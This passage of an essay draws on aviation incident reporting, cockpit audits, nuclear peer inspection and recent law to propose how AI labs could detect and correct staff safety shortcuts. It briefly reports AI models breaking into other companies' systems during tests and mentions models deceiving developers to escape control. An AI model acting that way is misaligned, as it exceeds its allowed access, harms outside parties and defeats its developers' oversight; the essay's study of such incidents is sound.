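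No AI lab has announced a trial like this. A large lab could easily run one by asking engineers what their team lead emphasized last and showing the answers to half of the leads. The auditors would check whether each team had finished its required tests instead of walking around a factory.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

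The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and others send confidential reports of anything that seemed unsafe. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA gave the job to NASA because people would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the sender, alert whoever can fix the problem, and put the most useful reports in a public database.

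NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could mistake in bad weather. But NASA can't order fixes, and it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Reporting takes about 50,000 hours a year in total, according to PolicyRisk's *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh*.

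Pilots also have a reason to report because the FAA waives the fine or suspension for some violations if the person tells NASA within ten days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, one condition is that the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". A similar waiver in an AI lab would cover honest errors but not corner-cutting.

That exclusion is reasonable, since a blanket amnesty would let people cut corners and avoid punishment by filing a report. But a lab then needs another way to learn about deliberate shortcuts.

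Labs have adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic lets staff report non-compliance anonymously, and it described its review of the 2026 break-ins as blameless. But an internal channel warns only one company, as United's did in 1974. Google's models broke into other companies in May 2026 during tests built by Irregular, and Anthropic didn't start searching its own tests for similar incidents until late July. If Google knew in May, a confidential report to a shared system might have led the other labs to check their internet connections two months earlier.

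### Watching ordinary flights

People don't report what they no longer see as a problem. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations' aviation agency, warns that incident reports miss shortcuts that have become normal practice. It recommends putting trained observers in the cockpit on routine flights to record threats, errors and deliberate breaches of procedure.

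Each pilot must agree to this, and so must the pilots' union if they have one. Observers don't write down names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline promises not to discipline anyone for what they see. By 2002, researchers at the University of Texas had collected more than 6,000 observations, and no airline had used one against a pilot. Pilots seem to believe the promise, since crews deliberately broke a procedure on about half of the flights in the main archive, and some discussed doing so in front of the observer.

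Werfelman (2013) reported in *Intentionally Noncompliant* that crews who broke no procedure on purpose made an average of 2.1 other errors per flight. Crews with one deliberate breach averaged 3.9, and crews with two or more averaged 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather, so those don't explain the difference, but carelessness could.

Observing normal work is useful mainly because it shows managers whether a rule has a few violators or has stopped working. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) gives the example of a required callout during landing. If 5% of crews get it wrong, the problem may be with those crews, but if 50% do, the callout itself is probably badly designed. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, found deliberate breaches on 40% of 700 US Air Force transport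 flights. The Air Force responded by simplifying checklists and changing procedures, though Cord and Powell don't report whether breaches then became rarer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that following up helps. Werfelman reported that 4% of the observed flights had an unstable approach to the runway, but below 1% did at some airlines. Those airlines typically required pilots to stabilize the aircraft earlier, and talked to pilots who didn't. At many other airlines, managers received the results but were too busy with the latest crisis to use them.

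An audit takes six to twelve months, and the FAA recommends repeating it every three years, covering at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft. An AI lab could similarly have an outsider pick 50 required tests at random from recent releases and compare what the teams ran with what the policy required. If teams had shortened 10% of all tests, there would be about a 0.5% chance that the sample would include no shortened tests. If they had shortened 2%, that chance would be about 36%, so the lab would need a larger sample to rule out rare breaches.

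No lab is known to count how often its staff take safety shortcuts. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development logs comes closest, but its purpose is to find worrying conduct, including by employees. Staff who expect the logs to get them into trouble may start making awkward decisions in unrecorded conversations. A lab that wants an honest count of shortcuts would do better to keep the count separate from discipline.

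### Inspection by other companies

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that by about 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors every two years. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed yearly session where company heads see a ranking of the best and worst performers. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a nuclear executive said these chief executives "are really challenged by their peers".

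They accept this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Public opinion might turn against nuclear power, and US law makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant. The blogger Reddy argues that this gives each company a strong reason to monitor the others.

The political scientist Rees, who conducted well over one hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, credited INPO with a remarkable improvement in nuclear safety. The current chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised INPO's process in E&E News' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, calling it "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

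It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because government regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protesters who opposed new plants. INPO had already existed for more than 20 years when workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) wrote that some plant workers had told government inspectors they were reluctant to report problems to management.

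AI labs have a weaker version of this arrangement. Lawfare notes that every major lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management, but that the forum has no legal authority or government oversight and can't compel anyone to join. METR's 2026 assessment of four labs looked more like an inspection, though it was voluntary.

AI labs also have less reason than nuclear companies to help one another. Nuclear companies mostly sell electricity in different regions, while AI labs compete for the same customers and staff. No law makes one lab pay for another's accident. A disaster at one lab might still bring strict rules for all of them, but a lab that thinks it will beat its rivals may not see their safety as its own problem.

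### Aircraft carriers and their critics

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. They found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck of an American aircraft carrier could suspend flight operations without asking a superior.

The psychologist Karl Weick described in 1987 how a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent every plane in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day, the ship commended the seaman in a ceremony. Everyone on board could see that he had made a mistake, that reporting it had been expensive, and that his commanders were glad he had reported it.

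Other habits researchers noticed include treating small failures as warnings and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. A lab could adopt all of these, but the evidence that they cause high reliability is weak, because the researchers chose organizations that had done well and did not compare them with similar ones that lacked the habits. Studies that look only at disasters have a similar flaw, since they leave out the organizations that avoided them.

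Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in complex, closely linked systems, and he doubted that good habits could be enough to prevent them. He argued that even added safeguards make a system more complex.

Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons, which had a nearly perfect record, and sided mostly with Perrow. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence. The alarm that followed was miswired at an airfield in Wisconsin and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed aircraft. An officer stopped them on the runway.

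Sagan found many other close calls and concluded that the military had often hidden or explained away its failures instead of learning from them. A record without disasters can therefore make an organization look more reliable than it is. AI labs should be especially cautious about relying on their own records because they have released few very capable models, whereas a carrier crew launches planes thousands of times a year and usually sees at once when something has gone wrong.

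### Steps a lab could take by itself

Correcting a breach where colleagues can see it probably takes the least effort of any measure. The Groningen experiments on restored order support this approach, although later studies found smaller effects. OpenAI and Anthropic published their corrections after the 2026 break-ins, but there is no public evidence that labs routinely do this for small lapses.

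A lab could also put one person in charge of each safety requirement and let that person stop a release. Naming a safety lead helped in the experiments with teams of AI agents, but that lead could also change any file. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a lab's safety staff report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule, and that managers who want to ship not be able to overrule a decision to halt. NASA's safety staff didn't have this independence.

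This would sometimes delay safe models, and someone the company blames only for accidents has a reason to stop work too often. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can halt a test, but under its 2025 framework the company's leaders decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release.

Barkett and colleagues also want labs to record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the managers' chain of command. A manager who has to write down a reason may think harder about it, and colleagues can later check whether it was good. But OpenAI executives reportedly answered the emailed warnings before the Hugging Face breach, and nothing changed, so the independent reader probably matters more than the written answer.

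The most demanding proposal, from Barkett and colleagues, is to require evidence of safety before a model moves to each new stage, such as wider internal use or public release. This would reverse the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced before Challenger, when they had to show that the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues also propose that teams imagine in advance which decisions could lead to a failure.

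OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier training is similar, while Anthropic now mostly recommends such requirements to the industry instead of promising to meet them alone. These requirements cause delays, and for some dangers nobody yet knows what good evidence would look like. People can also complete the required documents without answering the question, as NASA's signed approvals show. Barkett and colleagues did not test any of these recommendations.

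### What the law adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to promote a healthy risk culture. Besides the leadership and working reporting channels already mentioned, it suggests incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, as well as anonymous surveys that show staff are comfortable raising concerns. The surveys could be valuable if companies repeat them and regulators see the results, but a company could also satisfy the code's wording with a survey that nobody acts on.

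California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without identifying details. The scheme resembles the aviation system, but reporting is compulsory and brings no waiver of penalties.

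A shortened biology test would not count as an incident under the law, which mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The EU code is somewhat broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But both sets of rules apply mostly after harm occurs, and a habit of cutting corners can last for years without causing harm. Whistleblower protection and the duty to follow a published framework do more to address that habit.

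Rules from outside may also help careful organizations more than careless ones. Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, studied how nuclear plants carried out government-required safety reviews introduced after Three Mile Island. Plants with poor safety records tended to follow the requirements mechanically and kept performing poorly, while those with good records tended to adapt the reviews to their own way of working and kept performing well. Poor management may explain both the mechanical approach and the poor safety performance. Either way, a regulator can't assume that a lab has changed because it completed the paperwork.

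### Should a lab tell people about breaches?

Publicizing violations can make them seem normal, as Popitz feared, and news of corruption briefly increased shoplifting in Italy. But if a lab keeps quiet about a skipped test, nobody else can run the test or avoid the same mistake.

Suppose a lab's teams would skip 100 tests a year if nobody heard about earlier breaches, and nobody would run those tests later. Suppose also that disclosing breaches raised the number skipped to 137, matching the 37% increase in misconduct among financial advisers whose new colleagues had a record of it. Disclosure would still leave fewer gaps if it led people to run more than 37 of the 137 skipped tests (27%). The real figures are unknown, but a lab that both discloses and repairs breaches could plausibly do better than one that hides them.

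The established schemes all disclose something, and all hold something back.

| Scheme | What others learn | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting system | What happened and why, in a public database | Who reported it |
| Cockpit observation | The overall results and management's plan, sent to all pilots | Which crews did what |
| INPO | How each plant ranks, shown to company heads | The ranking, as far as the public is concerned |

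ICAO's manual stresses that pilots should receive the results together with the plan for improvement, and reports that they then welcome later audits. Signs that somebody disapproved of litter also reduced littering among strangers in a parking garage. This evidence favors telling staff about a specific breach soon after it happens, and explaining in the same message why it was wrong and how the team has fixed it. The message usually doesn't need to name the person, but it should explain the rule well enough that nobody has to guess what is forbidden, as OpenAI's staff had to after the October dismissals.

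Labs should take more care when telling staff how common breaches are. Accurate figures help where staff overestimate the problem, but if half of all teams skip a test, the lab should first fix the test or the schedule, then announce both the figure and the change. The board, regulators and outside evaluators should see the figure immediately, since they need it to judge the lab and can't copy the breach themselves.

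The public has a similar claim to know when a released model has missed a required test. But rival labs will also read the announcement, and they might take it as permission to skip tests too. They are less likely to if the company also says that it has delayed or withdrawn the model until the test is complete.

INPO's secrecy is harder to recommend to AI labs. It may help nuclear executives speak frankly, but they also share a financial interest in correcting the worst-performing plant. Without that interest, a private ranking of AI labs might cause brief embarrassment but no change in practice.

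Nobody has compared these forms of disclosure directly. A lab could do so by sending half its teams a notice that only describes a breach and the other half a notice that also describes the repair. It could then count how many tests each group skips and how many it reports or completes.
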